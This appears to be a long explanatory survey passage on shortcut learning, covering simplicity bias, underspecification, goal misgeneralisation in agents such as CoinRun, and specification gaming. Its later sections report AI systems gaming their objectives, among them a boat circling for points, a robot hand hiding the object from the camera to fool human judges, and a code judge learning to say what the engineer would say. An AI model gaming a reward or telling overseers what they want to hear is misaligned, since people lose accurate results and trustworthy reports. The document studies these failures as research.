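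In one study, researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples with two features, one of which, the shortcut, was more available, meaning easier for a network to extract. They then tested the networks on a grid of 900 combinations of the features and compared their answers with those of the statistically optimal classifier. Some reliance on the shortcut is optimal when the features are correlated, so the researchers counted only the excess as bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the shortcut. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one such case. Deeper networks were more biased.

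The bias almost disappeared in linear models. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, whether the units were ReLUs (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) or used the smoother tanh function.

That result differs from the 9 to 1 example, where a linear classifier still relies more on the larger number, because of noise. When the classes overlap, a linear classifier's loss has a single lowest point, and a feature three times as large ends up with a weight a third as large. When both features are perfect, many combinations of weights fit the data, and the path of gradient descent determines which one training reaches. With nonlinear units, the path can matter in both cases.

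The same study repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape to encode one of the features. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When that shape was four times as large as the other, the network did this even if the larger shape's colour was the less reliable guide. This may be why backgrounds in photographs have so much influence, since they usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

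The researchers also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the bird and background did not match, removing patches or colour from the background helped the network classify the bird more accurately. This evidence is a little weaker than that from the circle and square pictures, where only the size changed, because a background without colour may also be a less reliable guide to the label.

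Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkly skin. This preference fits the view that training favours the easiest pattern, since texture covers a large area and a network can detect it from any small patch. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues (2022), who showed trained networks images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. As they faded the texture in the background, the networks classified more often by shape. But fading changes only the test images, so the experiment shows what influences a trained network, not why training produced the preference. Texture is also a reliable guide to the class of many ImageNet photographs, so a learner that favoured reliable patterns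 would use it too.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Very wide networks are easier to analyse, because each weight hardly changes during training. The main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs x and x′:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x would change if each weight increased slightly. If K is large, a training step on x′ also changes the output on x a great deal. In a wide enough network K stays practically constant, so we can calculate the course of training in advance.

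The calculation splits the network's output into eigenfunctions, patterns across the examples that training corrects independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. With a squared-error loss, the error left in pattern i after time t is

error_i(t) = e^(−ηλ_i t) × error_i(0)

In a linear model, two unrelated features with scales of 3 and 1 have eigenvalues in the ratio 9 to 1. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the first, it has removed only 40% of the error along the second.

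Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut attribute. They assumed a linear network, unlimited data and bell-shaped clusters. Under these assumptions, the directions of the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

Learning a feature first does not by itself mean relying on it at the end. For the finished network, they derived the weight of each cluster's direction. If π is the cluster's share of the data, the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and σ² is the variance within the clusters, the weight has the size

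π / (σ² + π)

If one cluster has 95% of the data and another has 5%, a variance of 1 gives weights of 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of about 10 to 1. A variance of 0.01 gives weights of 0.99 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. The shortcut keeps its advantage after training only because the examples scatter around their centres.

Lim and colleagues take this as a reason shortcuts persist, and show that a strong penalty on large outputs does not remove the effect. But the formula describes the best linear fit to the data, which any method that minimised the same loss would reach, so it supports the first view at least as well as the second. Only the result about speed concerns training itself.

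*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* also gives a kernel proof that wide ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features, while linear networks do not. The proof measures how much the learned function changes shape when the features are rescaled. In this setting a linear network has only one eigenfunction, so its shape cannot change and the measure is always zero, even though that eigenfunction weights each feature by the square of its scale, which for scales of 3 and 1 is again 9 to 1. For ReLU networks, the features first differ in the ninth derivative of the measure, and the proof replaces the true kernel with an approximation. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and the experiments are better evidence that the bias is large.

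### A proof without the linear approximation

Real networks change their internal features as they learn, which a constant kernel does not capture. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network without assuming the kernel stays constant.

Each example in the problem is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, known as exclusive or (XOR), is hard for a simple learner because neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other entries are noise. Every training step uses a fresh batch of random examples.

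Training goes through these phases:

- **Alignment.** Very early on, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
- **Growth.** The shortcut weights then grow exponentially until they decide almost every answer. The XOR weights grow at a similar relative rate, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about √d.
- **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of training. The network is already confident on the examples that fit the shortcut, so they produce little gradient. The shortcut weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

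Under the theorem, after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The proof requires large batches and small starting weights. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, which means that exceptions to the shortcut must become vanishingly rare as the number of entries grows. The theorem therefore covers the case in which learning anything beyond the shortcut would improve accuracy the least.

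Only the suppression phase requires such rare exceptions. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough constant share of exceptions, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and some hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, with the shortcut remaining in a separate group of units.

For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated how fast the XOR weight grows once the shortcut has settled:

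R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This value is 0.44 when 20% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. On this view, the shortcut delays learning of the intended rule, and the delay gets longer as exceptions get rarer.

The networks of Shah and colleagues never stopped relying on a feature that was only 95% predictive, possibly because they were trained on the same examples repeatedly. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training labels, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, which then no longer produced any gradient. A network that always gets fresh examples cannot memorise the exceptions. If this explanation is correct, the preference for simple patterns lasts longest where a network can memorise the cases that contradict them.

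### Noise in the data and noise in the optimiser

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also found that memorisation helps preserve shortcuts. They model training as a game in which each example is a player whose strategy is to push the weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples, and a few examples switch strategy at random.

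The game has two stable outcomes. Either every example pushes towards the core feature, or every example pushes towards the shortcut. If each step averages over the whole training set, an early majority for the shortcut sets the direction for all examples, and training eventually settles on the shortcut. With small random batches, some batches by chance contain mostly examples that push towards the core feature. These examples then get a high payoff, and training can settle on the core feature instead.

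In the model, random variation between batches reduces reliance on the shortcut, but noise in the images increases it because the network can use that noise to memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

The mathematics assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. Some evidence supports this assumption. In a small network trained on coloured digits, Li and colleagues found three units that represented the digit and one that represented the colour. The XOR simulations also produced separate groups.

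The experimental evidence for the effect of batches is weaker. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label 90% of the time. Training on the full set at each step gave 97.10% test accuracy, and batches of 128 gave 98.06%. Colour alone would give about 90%, so both networks had clearly learned the digits, and their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues report that smaller batches also reduced a direct measure of shortcut bias. But Shah and colleagues trained with small batches too, and their networks used only the simplest feature. Batch noise may help when the core feature is already fairly easy to learn.

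### Shortcuts across the layers

One might expect a network to learn a simple pattern in its early layers, which detect things like edges and colours. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* tested this by training pairs of networks at the same time, one on clean images and the other on images with a shortcut, such as a faint digit in the corner that matched the class. The two networks shared some layers, so the researchers could work out how much of the extra error came from each part.

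Researchers divided four vision architectures into six blocks each and found that no single block accounted for the shortcut. The early and middle blocks mostly made the shortcut easier for later layers to use, while the late blocks mostly stopped using the core features. The blocks that made the shortcut easier to use varied a lot. In a small vision transformer, a shortcut based on a digit in the corner of the image entered mainly through the second and third blocks. A shortcut based on a person's gender entered mainly through the fifth block in all four architectures.

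The loss of core features was concentrated mainly in the final layer. With ResNet-18 and a strong corner digit as the shortcut, the error on clean images rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. Training only the final layer on clean images removed about three quarters of that increase. Across the datasets and architectures, it removed between 67% and 88% of the increase when the shortcut was present in nearly all training images.

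So the earlier layers still carried much of the information that the output did not use, which is why retraining only the last layer can work as a remedy. The preference for the easiest pattern is therefore less extreme than the artificial datasets suggest. However, these networks had already learned good features from ImageNet before they were exposed to any shortcut, and a network trained from random weights might never develop those features.

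### The same bias helps networks generalise

A large network can fit random labels, yet training on real ones usually finds a rule that works on new images. A common explanation is that training favours simple rules, which tend to generalise. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often therefore present this tendency as a benefit, a form of Occam's razor. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can prevent overfitting by stopping a network from learning weak features that hold only in the training set.

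This makes it hard to call simplicity bias a defect. A training method without it might avoid the shortcut but memorise the data instead. Whether the bias helps depends on whether the simple pattern is also the intended one, which cannot be determined from the mathematics of training. The bias can also do harm when there is no shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, a network may perform worse on one group than another, even when trained on equal numbers of examples from each, because that group is more complex for it to classify.

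A theory that explains both success and failure by simplicity also needs a definition of simplicity, fixed in advance. Researchers have measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in a boundary, the scale of a feature, its area in the picture and its eigenvalue in the kernel. These measures often agree, but they are different quantities. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier studies had to use partly artificial datasets because they had no general definition of a feature. The paper provides one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

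How easy a pattern is to learn also depends on the architecture. Given the same star-and-moon images, the fully connected network used location and the convolutional one did not. Researchers therefore can't tell which rule is easier from the images alone, and would have to measure it for a new architecture.

### Telling this view from the first

A network can ignore one of two equally predictive features without contradicting its data. Many of the striking results on simplicity bias involve such features, so they are compatible with a network that learns faithfully from its data and has to choose between the features somehow. The two views conflict only if a network ignores a feature that would have made it more accurate on the same kind of data, or if its choice changes while the information in the data stays the same.

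The noisy linear feature meets the first condition, since those networks lost about five percentage points on an ordinary test. The experiments on scale and area meet the second, because enlarging the circle changed ResNet-18's answers, which would not have happened if it had only followed the statistics. Together, these results are good evidence that how easily a feature can be extracted has an effect of its own, though they come from artificial data in which the researchers controlled every feature.

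Training for longer on fresh examples would also test whether availability affects only the speed of learning. If it does, the network should eventually approach the optimal classifier, as the XOR simulations suggest. If the gap remained however many new examples the network saw, the bias would have to do more than slow learning down.

The most useful evidence would be a successful prediction of which shortcut a network will learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), as summarised in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could read out more easily before training. Similar measurements on untrained networks could in principle identify the shortcut in a real dataset before anyone had seen the network fail. Lim and colleagues measured availability in real photographs and found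 higher values for shortcuts than for the true labels, but they chose those shortcuts by inspecting trained networks' errors.

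## Third view: the data do not say which rule was meant

In many cases, retraining a network does not produce the same shortcut every time, which suggests that ease alone does not decide what it learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained networks many times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on other kinds of data. They attribute this to underspecification, which means that many different rules fit the training data and pass the same tests equally well.

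Its simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic and involves no neural network. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows as

dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.25 and D = 20 grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The peak, however, depends on the product R = βD:

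share of people infected at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

Both diseases fit the early case counts, so fitting those counts more closely would not help. R, the average number of people each early patient infects, is 5 for one disease and 1.4 for the other, so infections peak at 48% and 4.5% of the population. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, the time patients stay infectious. Forecasters use outside information, such as how long that time is.

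On the third view, shortcuts also arise because the training process never received the information that would single out the rule the designers had in mind. This differs from cases where the unwanted pattern improves accuracy. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, using knowledge that may not be visible in the photograph, so the most accurate classifier has to use the ink. Every well-trained copy should then rely on the ink, and preventing this should lower accuracy. If the problem is underspecification, copies should differ from one another, and ruling out the shortcut should not lower accuracy on an ordinary test.

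### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, to ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the copies on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

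| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones.

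This is weaker support for the view than it looks. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while changing the seed typically moved it by about two, so nearly all the damage was common to all 50 copies. Pixelation does destroy detail, but BiT still recognised more than half of the same images, so they still contained much of the information that ResNet-50 missed. A weakness that every copy shares suggests that the learner is biased towards certain patterns. D'Amour and colleagues correctly point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good rules. But if no seed ever leads to a particular rule, training is in effect biased against it.

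Their language experiments are more convincing. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which one of the two candidates was a profession, such as a doctor, and the wording made clear whom the pronoun meant. They measured how closely each model's response to "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as an earlier study had found between different types of model. On a second task, rating the similarity of sentences, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy had little relation to how much a model relied on the stereotype, so a model could do the task well without it.

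The same thing happened with ten networks for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the random seed used when adapting them to retinal photographs. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test images. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four camera types used in training, but not on the new one.

Another 15 networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the main measure. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that the diagnosis does not require, the scores fell and varied more. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, as expected if it did not need that cue. By the same standard, the fragile image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues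 studied are not purely a matter of underspecification, because removing them through adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule gives wrong answers, but an agent that has done so may navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

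The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

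The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference came from skill at staying alive, because the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets in which some levels had the coin in a random place. With just 2% of such levels, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and the failure rate fell further as the share rose. That is good evidence that the missing information mattered, since the network and the reward stayed the same. (If the set again had 100,000 levels, 2% would still be 2,000 counterexamples.)

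The training levels fitted more rules than "get the coin" and "go right". The agent's network has one output that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to it. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the agent had been acting on the critic's estimate, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran through all 114 times it got there. From the same levels and the same reward, the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, while the action output had learned to keep moving right.

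### Why a correct reward is not enough

The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, so this failure differs from those caused by a flawed reward, which the fourth view covers. An agent that exploits a flawed reward gets a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent got a low score on its training reward once the coin had moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same distinction and uses the moved coin as its example.

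Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* why a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Training uses the reward only in situations the learner encounters. Two policies (rules for choosing actions) that behave equally well in all of those situations get the same score, even though they would score differently elsewhere. Which policy training produces then depends on the learner's built-in biases and on chance.

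One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A program learns how to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The program happens to find 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and flying at night. These are the scores for one of her past bookings:

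| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Alice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice took in each of her two bookings. Each time, she chose the only non-stop flight, so her choices show that she dislikes stops but not whether she prefers high or low prices. Given two non-stop flights, the program will book the more expensive one. If the prices are equal, it will book the one at night.

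Another example involves a deep network agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given at the start. In training, it could follow an expert that visited them in the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed the bot and repeatedly lost points, although its inputs included the reward it was getting, and it scored lower than random movement would have. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of ability and did less harm.

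This can happen without reinforcement learning. The prompt for the language model Gopher contained ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. The prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known, but all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask something before answering".

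Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples show that the failure can happen with a correct reward, but give little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### When the deciding cases are rare

In CoinRun, no training level distinguished the goals. A more realistic training set would contain a few levels that do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how much those few can help. It calls a level distinguishing if an agent could do as well as possible at the wrong goal and still fall clearly short on the right one.

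Suppose returns (total rewards) range from 0 to 1 and 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can lose at most 1 point in that level and loses nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most 0.001. If ignoring the real goal lowers the return by 0.5 in a distinguishing level, the average loss is 0.0005. Training rarely gets that close to the best possible score, so it may well stop at a policy with the wrong goal.

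The paper's first theorem makes this precise. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and C the return a policy can lose in each by pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy meets that standard but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use, where it loses more than βC on average. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, so training may not find it.

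The second theorem concerns training that minimises the agent's regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it, instead of maximising the average return over a fixed mix. Regret in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the agent's return. An adversary, usually another program, searches for the worst mix. If the agent ignores the real goal, the adversary can build the mix entirely from distinguishing levels, and the average loss in the example rises from 0.0005 to 0.5.

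Any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the best return on whatever mix of levels it meets in use. The proof is short if the agent can observe the whole level. A perfect policy would have no regret in any level, so a policy within ε of perfect has at most ε regret in each level and therefore in any mix. This assumes that the adversary can find or create the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

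Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three maze games. In one, the cheese a mouse must reach usually lies in the top-left corner. In another, it usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is a good strategy, but not in levels where keys are plentiful. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

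With ordinary training, the agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Regret-based training needed fewer such levels. In the corner game, all versions of it produced the right goal at 1%. The most advanced version, which edits levels and is given the true best score for each, produced the right goal in all three games at every share above zero.

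Calculating the true best score requires solving every maze, and an equivalent calculation is impossible for most real tasks. A more practical version uses the best score the agent has achieved so far. In the key game, this version did worse than ordinary training when it also edited levels. Agents rarely got a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the adversary received regret estimates that were too low.

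The adversary could not select levels that distinguished the goals when training contained none and the edits could not create any. Once the researchers allowed edits that could create such levels, training could produce the right goal even if it started with none. A better objective can amplify information that distinguishes the goals, but it cannot supply it. Here, that information came from the design of the edits and a reward that was correct in the new levels.

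### When training contains no deciding case

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider the extreme case. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of best policies under every condition available in training. Their lemma applies to a training method that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges sharply from it outside those conditions, the method may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

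They apply this to an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" give identical answers throughout training. Their answers differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most want the system's help. Checking the labels more carefully would make no difference, because they contain no errors.

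The lemma follows almost directly from its definitions. Its important condition is that the method might produce any agent that does well in training. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others. If a method were biased strongly enough towards agents that answer honestly, the lemma would not apply, though nobody could confirm this from the agent's behaviour in training alone.

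### What the view adds to learner preference

No finite set of examples determines a rule without further assumptions. For example, some rule labels every cow in the training photographs correctly and labels all other cows as camels. In this broad sense, networks that generalise well are as underspecified as networks that fail, so underspecification alone cannot explain the difference. Shah, Varma and colleagues concede that their account does not predict which goal an agent will learn and "only tells us that both possibilities can occur". Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on what the model and training method favour, including simpler goals and goals that give more frequent feedback.

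Several of the agents also had training data that favoured the intended rule, but not strongly enough to overcome their bias towards a wrong one. In another of Shah and Varma's games, training rewarded an agent for collecting apples but never for picking up shields against monsters. It trained only on short games, in which monsters were almost always present, and in longer games it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese at random places within a region around a corner, and it kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, ordinary training did not correct the wrong rule even when 1% of levels contradicted it. The share of contradicting levels needed to correct the rule was about 1% for a dish and 10% for a corner, which suggests that learners adopt some wrong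 rules more readily than others.

When a learner has little preference between rules, chance can decide which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that this preference depended partly on which colour channel an agent used to detect the line. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Most of their agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the choice was between the gem and a green line, many chose the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed, which here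 also set the training mazes. Against a black background, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse. Channel choice accounted for only about half of the variation in the original preference.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A researcher who tested only a few agents would probably have missed it.

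Other choices that training leaves open are more predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, although training had never required a choice between two objects. For each agent, they scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a goal from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so the experiment cannot show how much the results depend on the random seed. The yellow gem result had suggested that colour matters more than shape, so a preference found in one maze may not carry over to another.

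Retraining therefore does not consistently favour either the second or the third view. The CoinRun agents made the same mistake with every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried, while the BERT models differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes. Most likely, missing information determines which rules remain possible, and the learner's preferences determine which of those it learns, or chance does when the preferences are weak.

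The third view still adds that designers with different goals could produce the same training data, which no account of learner preference can show. Another designer could have built the same CoinRun levels, with the same rewards, to teach an agent to reach the end of each level. For that designer, the agent that ran past the coin would have learned the right goal, and one that turned back for it would have failed. No learner could satisfy both designers from the same training data, whatever its preferences.

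## Fourth view: the objective rewarded something else

The fourth view covers the opposite of the CoinRun case. The agent learned what its designers rewarded, but they had rewarded the wrong thing.

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes first-hand. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal test of reinforcement learning on racing games. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

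The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time, just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The game score here is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on a proxy in ways that defeat its purpose.

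*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to a goal. Such bonuses can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed value and a move earns the new position's value minus the old one's. Suppose the mouth of the lagoon is worth 3 and the far side 5. Crossing to the far side earns 2 points and returning loses 2, so a full circle earns nothing if later points count as much as earlier ones. The targets gave points on every visit and never took any away.

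### A block, a camera and an aircraft

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases in which an objective rewarded something its designers did not intend. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top and was easier than lifting and placing the block.

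A fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily miss a condition like this, and closing one loophole may open another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how a researcher, Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better by growing into a long pole with a heavy head and toppling over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

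People can often recognise success without being able to define it, so one could ask them to judge. OpenAI suggested that even a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But a judge's approval is a proxy too. In another OpenAI project, people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. In one task, the goal was for a robot to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

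Software can also compute the score incorrectly. In 1997 the researcher Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. This method copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats. A good controller had to stop the aircraft while putting little force on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, like the odometer of an old car, so the simulator recorded no stress.

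The evolved controllers show that specification gaming does not depend on gradient descent. Any sufficiently effective search for high scores can produce it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the task specification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and note that the same inventiveness, under a correct specification, produced a celebrated and unexpected winning move by the Go program AlphaGo. Collections of anecdotes do not show how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues, for example, chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" selection.

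### Why almost any proxy can be gamed

Could a careful designer find a proxy that is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

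J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. Raising the proxy score can leave the true score unchanged but never lower it.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms. That makes up for skipping the kitchen, so the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter.

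This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Take the first proxy again, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, nothing else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Expected reward is a sum over situations s and actions a:

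J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F_π(s, a)

Here F_π(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. One can picture each policy as a point with these frequencies as its coordinates, and each reward function as a direction in the same space. The reward ranks policies by how far they lie along its direction. When two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and the set of all policies contains two policies that differ by such a step. The only unhackable pairs are therefore rewards that rank every policy identically, and pairs in which one reward treats all policies as equal. The same is true if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, because that set also contains two policies that differ by such a step. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite.

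A proxy is hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Hackability therefore does not prove that optimising the proxy will end badly. A robot that fully optimised the attic-and-bedroom proxy would clean both rooms and earn its owner at least 2 points out of 3. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

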